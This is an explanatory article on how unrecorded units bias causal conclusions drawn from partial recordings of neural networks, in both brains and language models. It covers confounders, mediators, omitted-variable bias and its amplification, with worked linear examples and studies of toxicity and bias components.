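# Interpreting a network from some of its units: unmeasured contributors, leakage and sensitivity analysis

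## Recorded units, unrecorded units and the claims made from them

Scientists studying a large network can usually examine only part of it. A neuroscientist records a few hundred neurons in a mouse to work out which of them drive a decision. A researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models, tries to explain a language model's answer by examining some of its components. Both leave out most of the network, which can distort their results. For example, one neuron may appear to drive another when a third, unrecorded neuron drives both. Signals can also spill from one measurement into its neighbour, an error called leakage. When researchers cannot remove these errors, they can use sensitivity analysis to work out how a conclusion would change if the hidden influences were stronger or weaker than they assumed.

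### Units in brains and in language models

A unit is any internal element of a network whose activity someone can read. In a brain, the obvious unit is the neuron, a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Its activity is the number of spikes it fires in a given period. A single electrode contact picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, and software has to sort out which spike came from which cell. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) pooled recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The sorting produced 621,733 "units", some of them clusters of several neurons, and strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons. The number of cells a laboratory counts as recorded therefore depends partly on where it sets its threshold.

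Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text step by step. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple elements called neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units that analysts study: single neurons, attention heads, whole layer outputs, and directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Directions became popular because features, the properties of the input that a model represents, often don't correspond to individual neurons. Finding these directions requires training an extra model on top of the first, commonly a sparse autoencoder, which has omissions of its own.

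Recorded units are those whose activity enters the analysis. All other units are unmeasured, or hidden, whether the researcher could not record them or chose to leave them out.

### How much of a network gets recorded

In brains, electrodes can record only a small fraction of the neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023), and a mouse brain has on the order of a hundred million. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* estimates that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds roughly 92,000. The theoretical limit of spike sorting is roughly 100 cells per electrode, but actual yields are far lower. The Neuropixels probes used for the brain-wide mouse map yielded an average of 108 well-isolated neurons each, and a standard Neuropixels probe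 has 384 channels. The newest version has 1,536. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1,139 neurons per session with two of the newest probes in one mouse, or about one in every 90,000 in the animal's brain.

Microscopes can record more cells. Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory has recorded a million neurons at once across the mouse cortex, according to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*. That is still only about one per cent of the mouse's brain, and this kind of imaging is too slow to resolve individual spikes. Coverage is best in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but even there *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses 189 of the animal's 302 neurons.

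The number of neurons recorded affects what researchers find. When Chang and colleagues discarded part of their data to imitate older probes, the statistical links between neurons came out very different. In Vaziri's recordings, more than 90 per cent of the independent patterns of activity had no connection with the animal's movements or with anything it sensed, and their function is still unknown. A smaller recording would have missed most of these patterns, although earlier small recordings had predicted the animals' behaviour quite well.

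Every activation in a language model can be recorded, but there are very many of them. Even the small 12-layer model used as a test case in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has 4,096 MLP neurons per layer, or 49,152 in total. A single layer has 2 to the power of 4,096 possible groups of neurons, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Mueller and colleagues point out that the full computation is too large to interpret directly, so analysts keep the parts they judge most important. A small selection can still be enough for some purposes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found about a hundred MLP neurons that were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, though this does not show how much the other neurons normally contribute.

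When an analyst of a language model skips a component, the omission distorts the calculation in the same way as an unrecorded neuron, but the analyst can go back and measure the component.

### Prediction, change and direct connection

The harm done by unrecorded units depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The most modest claim is that a unit's activity predicts something, such as a stimulus, a choice or the activity of another unit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a researcher can tell from the activations at one layer whether the model will refuse, the evidence shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. A predictive claim can hold even when a great deal of data is missing, because if A predicts B in new recordings made under the same conditions,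 it does so whatever explains the relationship.

A claim about change goes further, because it is true only if altering the unit would alter something else. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, define causal influence this way: one neuron influences another if perturbing the first would change the activity of the second. A unit's activity can predict something without influencing it. Meshulam and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes silenced brain regions that seemed to be engaged in a decision and seen little effect on the animal's behaviour, perhaps because other regions also supported the decision.

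The most specific claim is that one unit connects directly to another. An experiment on worms shows how much this can differ from a claim that changing one unit changes another. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. Of the 23,433 pairs they measured, 1,310 passed a strict test for a response. The responding neuron was on average 2.1 steps from the stimulated one along the worm's known wiring, so many of the signals had probably passed through other cells or travelled outside the wiring. Many directly wired pairs counted as unconnected by the same kind of test. The experiment measured effective connections, meaning the influence of one recorded unit on another, including any that travels through units in between. Lepperød and colleagues describe inferring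 direct connections from effective ones as an unresolved problem. A wiring diagram does not settle the matter either, because it shows the possible paths but not how strongly each one acts.

The field's vocabulary blurs these distinctions. Chang and colleagues looked for "Granger causal" links, which exist where the past activity of one neuron improves the forecast of another's. The review *Identification of interacting neural populations* calls the name something of a misnomer, because the method measures prediction and gives no evidence of causation unless confounding is highly improbable. Mehler and Kording criticize "connectivity" and "information flow" for the same reason, and include a 2008 paper of Kording's among their examples.

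### Hidden confounders and hidden mediators

Suppose two recorded units, A and B, rise and fall together, but neither acts directly on the other. A hidden unit C could be responsible in two different ways. In these diagrams, an arrow means "influences" and brackets mark the hidden unit.

```
Hidden confounder            Hidden mediator

      (C)
     ↙   ↘                   A → (C) → B
    A     B
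```

A confounder is a variable that influences both the unit under study and the outcome. On the left, C influences both A and B, but A does not influence B. A mediator is a unit through which one unit influences another. On the right, A influences B through C.

A researcher who fails to record a mediator between A and B can still correctly conclude that A influences B, and is wrong only in adding that they connect directly. A hidden confounder is worse, because A may not influence B at all. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, simulated two unconnected neurons and added the same slowly drifting signal to both. Regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data, estimated a positive influence of one on the other, and the error did not shrink as the simulated recordings grew longer.

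Mehler and Kording make the general argument that any joint pattern of activity in two neurons could come from a single third neuron that feeds them both. If neuron A does drive neuron B, one can always imagine a second network in which a neuron C supplies A with its activity and sends B the signal that A would have sent. Recordings of A and B alone would be identical in the two networks. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) concludes that every purely observational data set from a brain has far more confounders than observed variables. The number of confounders does not determine the size of the error, since many small influences may partly cancel and only those that reach both A and B matter. Mehler and Kording reply that nobody has a convincing reason to think the recorded neurons are more important than the unrecorded ones. That puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the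 causal claim, which seems right.

Neuroscientists often treat a recorded neuron as a mediator, asking whether a stimulus changes its activity and whether that activity in turn changes behaviour. According to *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* (2019), recordings can answer this only if no unknown causal path links the three, and in a brain something else can nearly always affect both the neuron and the behaviour.

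An intervention can tell the two diagrams apart. To intervene is to set a unit's activity from outside instead of only observing it. Once the researcher sets A, its value no longer depends on C, so any arrow from C into A disappears:

```
Hidden confounder            Hidden mediator

        (C)
           ↘                 set A → (C) → B
    set A    B

B does not respond           B responds
```

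Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. A magnet will tell them apart, but looking at them, weighing them or picking them up will not. In animals the usual tool is optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Neuropixels Opto, a probe from 2026, both emits the light and records the neurons' activity. The Princeton neuroscientist Ilana Witten says in The Transmitter's *Perturb and record optogenetics probe aims precision spotlight at brain structures* that understanding a computation requires researchers "to both perturb and record". In a language model the researcher overwrites an activation while the model runs and lets the rest of the computation proceed. In both cases, intervening on A in the right-hand diagram shows that A influences B, but not that the signal went through C.

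### A network of three units

Real networks seldom offer so clean a choice, because a unit can influence another and share an input with it at the same time. The smallest network with this property has three units:

```
          (C)
     0.8 ↙   ↘ 0.5
        A  →  B
          0.3

C = noise                        (variance 1)
A = 0.8 × C + noise              (variance 0.36)
B = 0.5 × C + 0.3 × A + noise    (variance 0.42)
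```

A researcher records A and B but not C. The noise term in each equation stands for everything else that affects the unit, and the three noise terms are independent. In equations of this kind, the value on the left is computed from the values on the right, never the reverse (Pearl, 2013, *Linear Models*). Raising A from outside therefore raises B and leaves C unchanged. The number on an arrow is the change in the receiving unit when the sending unit rises by one and everything else stays fixed. A's true effect on B is 0.3, and because there is no mediator, 0.3 is also the strength of the direct connection.

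The researcher sees none of these numbers and has to estimate A's effect from the recordings, which takes a little statistics. Imagine, separately from the network above, two neurons that fire as follows in five short time windows:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes from the first neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Spikes from the second neuron | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Both neurons have a mean of 3 spikes per window. Variance measures how far a neuron's spike counts are from their mean. It is the average of the squared distances from the mean, which is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2 for the first neuron and 0.8 for the second. Covariance measures whether the two neurons' counts vary together. It is calculated by multiplying the two neurons' signed distances from their means in each window and averaging the products, which gives 1.2 here.

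The regression slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the neuron used as the predictor, 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. It is the steepness of the straight line that best predicts the second neuron from the first, so each extra spike from the first goes with 0.6 of an extra spike from the second, on average. Predicting the first from the second gives a different slope, 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. The correlation is the same in both directions. It is the covariance divided by the square roots of both variances, about 0.95 here, and always lies between −1 and 1, where 0 means that no straight line helps with the prediction. Neither the slope nor the correlation shows what would happen to the second neuron if someone forced the first to fire.

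In the three-unit network every unit has variance 1. C is multiplied by 0.8 in its effect on A, so it contributes 0.8 squared, or 0.64, to A's variance, and noise adds 0.36. For B, C contributes 0.25, A contributes 0.09, the tendency of A and C to rise together adds 0.24, and noise supplies the remaining 0.42. Researchers can put real recordings on the same scale by subtracting each unit's average and dividing by its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. An activity of 1 then means one standard deviation above average, and the slope, covariance and correlation between two units are all the same number.

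Suppose this researcher has unlimited recording time, so that chance plays no part. They fit a line that predicts B from A and read its slope as the influence of A on B. The true influence is 0.3, but C, which the researcher does not know exists, pushes A and B in the same direction. The slope will therefore be greater than 0.3, and the researcher will overestimate A's effect on B.

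## How an unmeasured unit biases an estimated effect

The size of the researcher's error follows from B's equation:

```
B = 0.5 × C + 0.3 × A + noise
```

C is hidden, but it drives A, so A's activity contains information about C's. The line that best predicts C from A has a slope equal to their covariance divided by A's variance, 0.8 / 1 = 0.8. Any value of C is therefore the sum of a part that follows A and a leftover that has no correlation with A:

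```
C = 0.8 × A + leftover
```

Putting this into B's equation gives

```
B = 0.5 × (0.8 × A + leftover) + 0.3 × A + noise
  = 0.7 × A + (0.5 × leftover + noise)
```

Nothing in the last bracket correlates with A, so to the researcher it looks like ordinary noise, and the fitted slope is 0.7. That is more than twice the true effect. The same steps work for any weights:

```
estimated effect = true effect + (hidden unit's effect on the outcome)
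                                 × (slope of the hidden unit on the recorded one)

0.7 = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8
```

The product at the end is the omitted-variable bias. Its second factor is the slope for predicting C from A, even though the influence runs from C to A. This slope matches the weight on the arrow here only because both units have variance 1. If extra noise raised A's variance to 1.6, the weight would still be 0.8, but the slope would be 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 and the estimate would be 0.55. Variation in A that is unrelated to C reduces the bias.

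### Which way the error goes, and when it vanishes

Changing the signs of C's weights in the example changes the direction of the error:

| C's weight on A | C's weight on B | Estimated effect of A on B (true effect 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The estimate is too high if the hidden unit pushes both recorded units in the same direction, and too low if it pushes them in opposite directions. Here the second kind of bias makes an excitatory influence look weakly inhibitory. If C's weight on B were −0.375, the bias would be exactly −0.3 and would hide the real connection completely, so an estimate of zero is as suspect as a large one. A researcher who is confident that the only important hidden input excites both neurons can treat the estimate as an upper limit.

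The bias is zero if either factor is zero, meaning that C has no effect on B except through A, or that C and A are uncorrelated. Setting A at random from outside makes them uncorrelated. With several hidden units, the bias is the sum of their separate products. These products can cancel, but this can't be relied on. With several recorded units, the slope becomes the weight each one gets when all of them together predict the hidden unit. *Omitted Variable Bias in GLMs of Neural Spiking Activity* (Stevenson, 2018) shows this in matrix form. Every recorded unit can then absorb some of the hidden unit's effect.

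Neither factor depends on how long the recording lasts, so more data only reduces the error due to chance. With 100 independent time windows, the researcher's 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual range of values that fit the data, would run from about 0.56 to 0.84. With 10,000 windows it would run from 0.69 to 0.71, making the researcher more certain of the wrong number. Stevenson adds that regularisation, which penalises large weights to stop a model from fitting chance patterns, generally doesn't remove this bias either.

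The right slope for predicting B from A is 0.7 as long as conditions stay the same. If C became inactive in a new experiment, the best slope would drop to 0.3. Stevenson suggests that this may partly explain why models of neurons fitted in one condition often do badly in another.

### When recording another unit makes the estimate worse

An obvious remedy is to record more units and put them all into the regression. This works if the researcher happens to record C, since the regression then gives A its true weight of 0.3. But most additional units are not C. Suppose the researcher records a unit D that drives A with weight 0.5 and has no other connection:

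```
               (C)
          0.8 ↙   ↘ 0.5
   D   →    A   →   B
      0.5      0.3

A = 0.8 × C + 0.5 × D + noise    (variance 0.11)
```

A's variance is still 1, because D now supplies 0.25 of it and the noise correspondingly less. Regressing B on A alone still gives 0.7, while regressing B on both A and D gives 0.83.

Including D in a regression amounts to comparing moments at which D had the same activity. With D fixed, A's variance falls from 1 to 0.75, but C still contributes 0.64, so C's share rises from 64 per cent to 85 per cent. The regression removes D's contribution to A, which was unconfounded because D had no connection with C. The slope of C on A therefore rises from 0.8 to 0.8 / 0.75 = 1.07, and the bias rises from 0.4 to 0.53.

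*On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (Pearl, 2012) gives the general rule for linear networks on this scale. Including a unit D that drives A with weight *d* and has no other connection to B multiplies the existing bias by 1 / (1 − *d*²). If there was no bias, including D only makes the estimate less precise.

The regression explains more of B's variance, 54 per cent instead of 49, so a researcher who chose between the two models by predictive accuracy would choose the one with the worse estimate of A's effect. The regression also gives D a weight of −0.27, which looks like an inhibitory connection from D to B where none exists. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the recordings alone, because a network with no hidden unit, in which A drives B with weight 0.83 and D inhibits B with weight 0.27, would produce exactly the same data if all the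 noise were bell-shaped. Only outside knowledge about the wiring, or an intervention, can distinguish the two networks.

If the researcher knows that D affects B only through A, they can use D to recover the true effect of A on B. Dividing D's covariance with B (0.15) by its covariance with A (0.5) gives the true effect, 0.3. Statisticians call D an instrumental variable. Recordings of D can therefore improve the estimate or worsen it, depending on what the researcher knows and how they use the recordings.

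If D also drove B directly, leaving it out would add a bias of its own. Pearl works out when including such a unit gives less bias than leaving it out, and in this network D's direct weight on B would have to exceed 0.27. The riskiest units to include are those that predict A very well and B only weakly, so Pearl recommends choosing variables by their importance for the outcome rather than by how well they predict A. A neuroscientist therefore has reason to be wary of adding a neuron to the model just because it lies upstream of A.

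Adjusting for a genuine confounder can make an estimate worse if other confounders remain hidden. Suppose the original network has a second hidden unit, E, that excites A with weight 0.4 and inhibits B with weight 0.5. E contributes a bias of −0.2, which cancels half of C's, so a researcher who records only A and B estimates 0.5. If the researcher also records C and adjusts for it, C's bias disappears and no longer offsets E's. Holding C fixed also amplifies E's bias to −0.56, for the same reason as before. The estimate falls to −0.26, which has the wrong sign, even though C is the largest confounder in the network. In one simulation, *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) reports an error about 65 per cent larger after adjusting for a variable that blocked a real confounding path. That variable strongly affected the treatment, the counterpart of A, and barely affected the outcome.

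Adding a recorded unit to a regression can also create a bias. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) describes a case that is easy to imagine in a brain. Two independent hidden units drive a recorded unit F. One of them also drives A and the other also drives B. Nothing drives both A and B, so regressing B on A correctly estimates the effect as 0.3. If all four weights from the hidden units are 0.6, adding F to the regression halves the estimate to 0.15. Among moments when F is equally active, a weak signal from one hidden unit implies a strong signal from the other. Holding F fixed therefore correlates the two hidden units, which biases the estimated effect of A on B.

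This is not a reason to record fewer neurons, since a researcher can always leave a recorded unit out of the regression. But which units to include depends on how they are connected, which is often what the researcher is trying to find out.

### Spike counts and randomised stimuli

Linear regression can predict a negative number of spikes, so neuroscientists usually fit spike counts with Poisson regression, a type of generalised linear model (GLM). The expected count is the exponential of a weighted sum of the inputs, so each input multiplies the firing rate instead of adding to it. A weight of 0.3 on the stimulus means that a one-unit rise in the stimulus raises the rate by 35 per cent.

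The omitted-variable formula no longer applies exactly, and Stevenson notes that no equally simple formula replaces it. The bias vanishes only if the change in firing rate that the hidden variable causes is uncorrelated with the recorded variables. A hidden variable that is itself uncorrelated with them can still cause bias. Stevenson correctly concludes that the bias can occur even in a properly randomised experiment, but what it distorts depends on the model.

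Suppose a Poisson neuron has rate exp(0.3 × stimulus + 0.5 × hidden), where the stimulus is random and the hidden input is independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance 1. Averaging over the hidden input multiplies the rate by exp(0.125), or 1.13, whatever the stimulus. A researcher who doesn't know about the hidden input therefore overestimates the neuron's baseline firing by 13 per cent but gets the stimulus weight right. According to *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (2021), when a variable is unobserved in a randomised experiment, generalised linear regression reliably recovers a constant effect only for Gaussian and Poisson responses. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026), on medical data, adds the condition that every count covers the same length of time.

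The estimated weight is biased, however, if the hidden input changes how strongly the neuron responds to the stimulus. Suppose the stimulus is either on or off, and its effect in the exponent averages 0.3 but rises by 0.5 for each unit of the hidden input. Poisson regression then gives a weight of 0.425, even with perfect randomisation. This correctly describes the increase in the average firing rate but overstates the neuron's typical response.

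Logistic regression has a more serious problem. Researchers use it when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a neuron fires within a millisecond or whether a language model's answer is toxic. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, give an example in which a randomly assigned treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 at every value of a second variable. Leaving that variable out reduces the estimated odds ratio to about 1.6. Confounding can't explain the drop, because the treatment is random. The ratio falls because most values of the second variable nearly determine the outcome, with or without the treatment, so the treatment changes the average probability rather little. Daniel and colleagues regard 10 and 1.6 as correct answers to different questions. A researcher can go wrong by adding a variable to a logistic regression, seeing the weight change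 and taking the change as proof of a confounder.

### Three recordings analysed twice

Stevenson reanalysed three public recordings from other laboratories to see how much omitted variables matter in real data. For each neuron he fitted the usual Poisson model of its tuning, which is how its firing rate depends on one variable, such as movement direction. He then added a variable that such models commonly leave out and measured how the tuning changed. In the table, modulation is how much the firing rate varies with the original variable, and fit is pseudo-R², where 0 means the model predicts no better than a constant firing rate.

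| | Motor cortex | Hippocampus | Visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and task | Monkey reaching for one of eight targets | Rat foraging in an open space | Anaesthetised monkey viewing moving gratings |
| Neurons | 81 | 68 | 90 |
| Original variable | Reach direction | Position | Direction of the grating |
| Added variable | Reach speed | Speed and heading | Combined activity of the other recorded neurons |
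| Average change in modulation | −3% | −9% | −15% |
| Fit before and after | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.26, 0.43 |

The motor cortex result is smaller than one might expect, given that the monkey's average speed differed by as much as 35 per cent between directions and the neurons responded to speed. Some neurons fired more during fast reaches and others fired less, so the errors went in both directions and largely cancelled in the average. The change in modulation varied widely across neurons, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. It was statistically significant in about 14 per cent of them, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance at the threshold Stevenson used.

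The hippocampal neurons were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. The rat's speed and heading varied with its position, and its average speed inside a cell's preferred area ranged from 80 to 135 per cent of its overall average. Adding speed and heading to the analysis didn't shift the preferred areas consistently, but it showed that part of the apparent response to position was a response to speed or heading. In one example cell, that part was 27 per cent of the modulation.

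In visual cortex, the 15 per cent drop came mostly from fluctuations that the neurons shared from trial to trial. The added variable there is the combined activity of the other neurons. Those neurons also respond to the direction of the grating, so their activity could have reduced the estimated effect of the stimulus simply by duplicating it. Stevenson tested this by shuffling each neuron's responses separately among trials with the same grating direction. Every neuron kept its average response to each direction, but the tendency of neurons to fire more or less together on a given trial disappeared. If duplicated tuning had caused the drop, the drop would have survived the shuffle. It shrank to 1 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.

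The three results may not all show confounding. The experimenters chose the targets and the gratings, so nothing in the monkeys' brains could have influenced that choice. The original model of visual cortex therefore had no confounder for the effect of the grating's direction on a neuron's firing. Speed in the reaching task and at least part of the shared activity in visual cortex behave more like mediators between the stimulus and the neuron. The larger models address the narrower question of how much tuning remains when speed or shared activity stays the same. The hippocampal case is closer to the network of A, B and C, because the rat chose where to go and how fast.

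The same paper covers a case in which the missing variable is the activity of unrecorded cells. Models of a single neuron often include its own recent spikes, to capture effects such as the brief pause after each spike, but the neuron's inputs are usually unknown. A slowly varying input makes a neuron fire repeatedly within a short time, so past spikes predict later ones without causing them. In Stevenson's simulations, a neuron whose spikes only suppressed its own firing could appear to excite itself when the model omitted the input.

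Stevenson found signs of this in recordings of spontaneous activity from 62 visual cortex neurons. Adding the summed activity of the other neurons, as a stand-in for the missing input, reduced the estimated influence of a spike over the following 50 milliseconds by 15 per cent. It also made the neurons look more stable, because the firing rate above which activity would run out of control in a simulation based on the fitted model rose from 80 to 143 spikes per second. The summed activity of 61 neighbours is a poor substitute for the thousands of inputs a cortical neuron receives, so the remaining bias could be large. Stevenson also points out that adding one omitted variable doesn't guarantee that no others are missing.

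### Toxic output and the topic of conversation

In a language model, the omitted variable can also be a property of the text that affects many units at once. Researchers have tried to find the components that produce toxic output, such as insults and hate speech, so they can switch them off. Some topics attract more toxic language than others, and *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) gives politics as an example. A component that responds to political text will tend to be active when the output is toxic, even if it does not contribute to the toxicity. Here topic is C, the component is A and toxicity is B.

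Fotouhi and colleagues had two small models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, complete text openings, and had GPT-4 label the completions as toxic or not. About 7.5 per cent of Bloomz's completions and 5.2 per cent of Phi-3-mini's were toxic. The researchers sorted the openings into three topic groups by similarity. They then estimated how much of the opening's effect on toxicity passed through each of the model's MLPs, once in the usual way and once after weighting the examples so that topic and opening were no longer linked. After the adjustment, the contributions were spread more evenly over the MLPs, especially in Bloomz. The unadjusted estimates had overstated how much a few MLPs contributed.

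The evidence is thin, and the researchers call their experiments preliminary. They had not yet switched off the MLPs they identified to see whether toxicity fell. Their topics were also very coarse. In Bloomz the three groups had similar toxicity rates (8.7, 6.6 and 7.5 per cent), and by the omitted-variable formula a confounder that hardly changes the outcome can produce only a small bias. A finer division would presumably reveal topics more strongly linked to toxicity, and the bias they cause would remain in results adjusted only for the coarse topics.

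Another way to deal with topic is to choose data in which it can't vary. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) looks for toxic layers in five small models by comparing activity on toxic and neutral prompts. One of its data sets divides prompts by a toxicity score, so the two halves can differ in topic. The other, ParaDetox, pairs each toxic sentence with a rewrite that keeps the meaning and removes the toxicity. Topic is the same within each pair, so it can't correlate with the component's activity, and the second condition for zero bias holds for topic. A polite rewrite can still differ from the original in length or formality. The layers that stood out were near the start in Qwen2.5 and TinyLlama, but were layers 19 to 23 in Llama 3.2.

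Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, tried to adjust for topic, meaning and style without measuring any of them. They trained a small model to compress the activity of a language model's attention heads into 32 numbers, used those numbers in place of the hidden confounder, and ranked each head by its estimated effect on toxicity with the numbers held fixed. The standard method ranks heads by how accurately their activity predicts toxicity. They then changed the activity of the chosen heads while the language model wrote. An automatic classifier rated the text less toxic with their selection than with the standard one in all 12 combinations of model and data set. Human raters saw toxicity fall by 23.3 per cent with their selection and 15.4 per cent with the standard one, compared with the unaltered model. That gap is about one output in fifty, in a sample of 60, so the classifier's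 results are stronger evidence.

Better detoxification is some evidence that the adjustment removed a bias, but it doesn't establish that the 32 numbers captured the confounders. Wang and colleagues warn that if the numbers didn't capture them, the chosen heads may not be the ones that cause toxicity.

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that the omitted-variable formula also applies to deep networks. A network trained without a relevant variable learns the true effect of its input plus the average effect of the missing variable for inputs of that kind. For example, if alcohol misuse is more common among men, a network trained to detect it from brain scans will assign a higher risk to any brain that looks male.

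Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that a popular remedy, forcing the network's predictions to be uncorrelated with the confounder, generally fails. In the three-unit network, the biased prediction of B is 0.7 × A. Removing everything that C can predict leaves 0.7 × (A − 0.8 × C), which is uncorrelated with C, but the weight on what is left of A is still 0.7 when it should be 0.3. Including C when estimating the weight corrects the bias.

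That requires knowing what C is, and a plausible guess can be wrong. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias in two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method uses questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, labels an answer unfair if it picks a group, and scores heads by their contribution to unfair and fair answers. Picking a group takes few words and declining takes many, so Alam suspected that the scores reflected answer length. Head scores based on length alone correlated with the fairness scores at −0.95 in Qwen and −0.77 in Llama. Four further checks also supported this explanation.

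Alam then asked Qwen the same 60 questions under new instructions, one asking for a long explanation and another for a single short sentence, so that short answers could be fair and long ones unfair. Within the short-answer condition, length explained 1 per cent of the variation in the scores. Pooling answers to different prompts had made length look important because the prompts affected both length and score. Prompt identity alone explained 64 per cent of the variation.

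The diagnosis of a confounder was itself biased by an omitted variable. Ruling out length still didn't show that the heads encode unfairness. Under the short-answer prompt, answers labelled unfair almost always named a social group (a correlation of 0.95), partly because the labelling rule looks for group names. Unfairness and the naming of a group vary together too closely for any adjustment to separate their effects, and Alam concludes that only eliciting the answers differently would.

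## Unmeasured units on the path between measured ones

The hidden unit C caused trouble by driving two recorded units at once. A hidden unit can also lie between two recorded units and pass one's signal on to the other. In this network A excites B directly, and also excites a hidden unit H that inhibits B:

```
          (H)
     0.8 ↗   ↘ −0.9
        A  →  B
          0.5

H = 0.8 × A + noise
B = 0.5 × A − 0.9 × H + noise
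```

A researcher who records only A and B sees H's equation folded into B's:

```
B = 0.5 × A − 0.9 × (0.8 × A + noise) + noise
  = −0.22 × A + (noise from H and B)
```

The regression slope is −0.22, so A appears to inhibit B even though its connection to B is excitatory. As with omitted-variable bias, the slope is the true weight of 0.5 plus the product −0.9 × 0.8. But here the arrow runs from A to H, so the product is part of A's influence on B. If the researcher raises A by one from outside, B falls by 0.22. In the earlier network, C's contribution of 0.4 would disappear under the same intervention.

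The weight of −0.22 correctly predicts what stimulating A will do to B, but it has the wrong sign for the synapse. If the researcher also records H and adds it to the regression, A's weight becomes 0.5, which is the correct value for the synapse but not for the effect of stimulating A.

Suppose H also excites itself with weight 0.2. Each unit of activity in H then produces another 0.2, which produces another 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. The indirect effect therefore grows from −0.72 to −0.90, and the effective connection becomes −0.40. If H instead inhibits itself with weight −0.44, the indirect effect shrinks to −0.50 and cancels the direct one. The researcher would then find no connection between the two neurons, even though they have a strong direct one.

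### A formula for any number of hidden units

The same substitution works for a linear network of any size. Put all the weights in a table W, with the weight from unit *j* to unit *i* in row *i* and column *j*, and split the table into four blocks:

- W_rr holds the weights from recorded units to recorded units.
- W_hr holds the weights from recorded units to hidden units.
- W_hh holds the weights among hidden units.
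- W_rh holds the weights from hidden units to recorded units.

Write x_r and x_h for the lists of recorded and hidden activities once the network has settled. Each unit's activity is the weighted sum of its inputs plus whatever arrives from outside the network:

```
x_r = W_rr x_r + W_rh x_h + outside input to recorded units
x_h = W_hr x_r + W_hh x_h + outside input to hidden units
```

Solving the second line for x_h gives

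```
x_h = (I − W_hh)^-1 (W_hr x_r + outside input to hidden units)
```

Here I is the identity matrix, the counterpart of the number 1, and the power −1 marks the inverse, the counterpart of division. Putting this into the first line leaves an equation in which recorded units appear to act only on one another, with the weights

```
effective weights = W_rr + W_rh (I − W_hh)^-1 W_hr
```

With the numbers from the example, this is 0.5 + (−0.9) × 1 / (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = −0.40.

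The inverse can be written as a series, just as 1 / (1 − 0.2) was:

```
effective weights = W_rr                     direct connection
                  + W_rh W_hr                paths through one hidden unit
                  + W_rh W_hh W_hr           paths with one step between hidden units
                  + W_rh W_hh W_hh W_hr      paths with two such steps
                  + ...
```

Each term multiplies the weights along every path of a given length and adds up the products. H's excitation of itself appears in paths that visit H more than once. The series has a finite sum only if activity circulating among the hidden units dies away. In a single pass through a transformer, signals run only from earlier layers to later ones, so the series has a finite number of terms, although a large model has an enormous number of paths.

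According to the formula, the hidden unit H changes the apparent effect of A on B because it lies on a path from A to B. It doesn't create an apparent effect of B on A, because no path runs from B to A.

The formula leaves out the error caused by outside input to the hidden units, which also reaches the recorded units and looks like noise there. If H drove both A and B, it would be a confounder as well as a mediator, and a regression would mix the two effects. Real hidden neurons can easily play both roles. The formula gives the result of setting A from outside, which a regression on recordings matches only when hidden fluctuations don't reach both A and B.

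### Spikes, delays and changing excitability

The effects of a spike take time to arrive and fade, so a single weight per connection is too simple. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues, 2018) derives the corresponding formula for a network of spiking neurons. In this model, a neuron's firing rate is a nonlinear function of all the spikes it has received, each weighted by a curve for how the spike's effect rises and decays. The effective connection is again the direct one plus a sum over all paths through hidden neurons.

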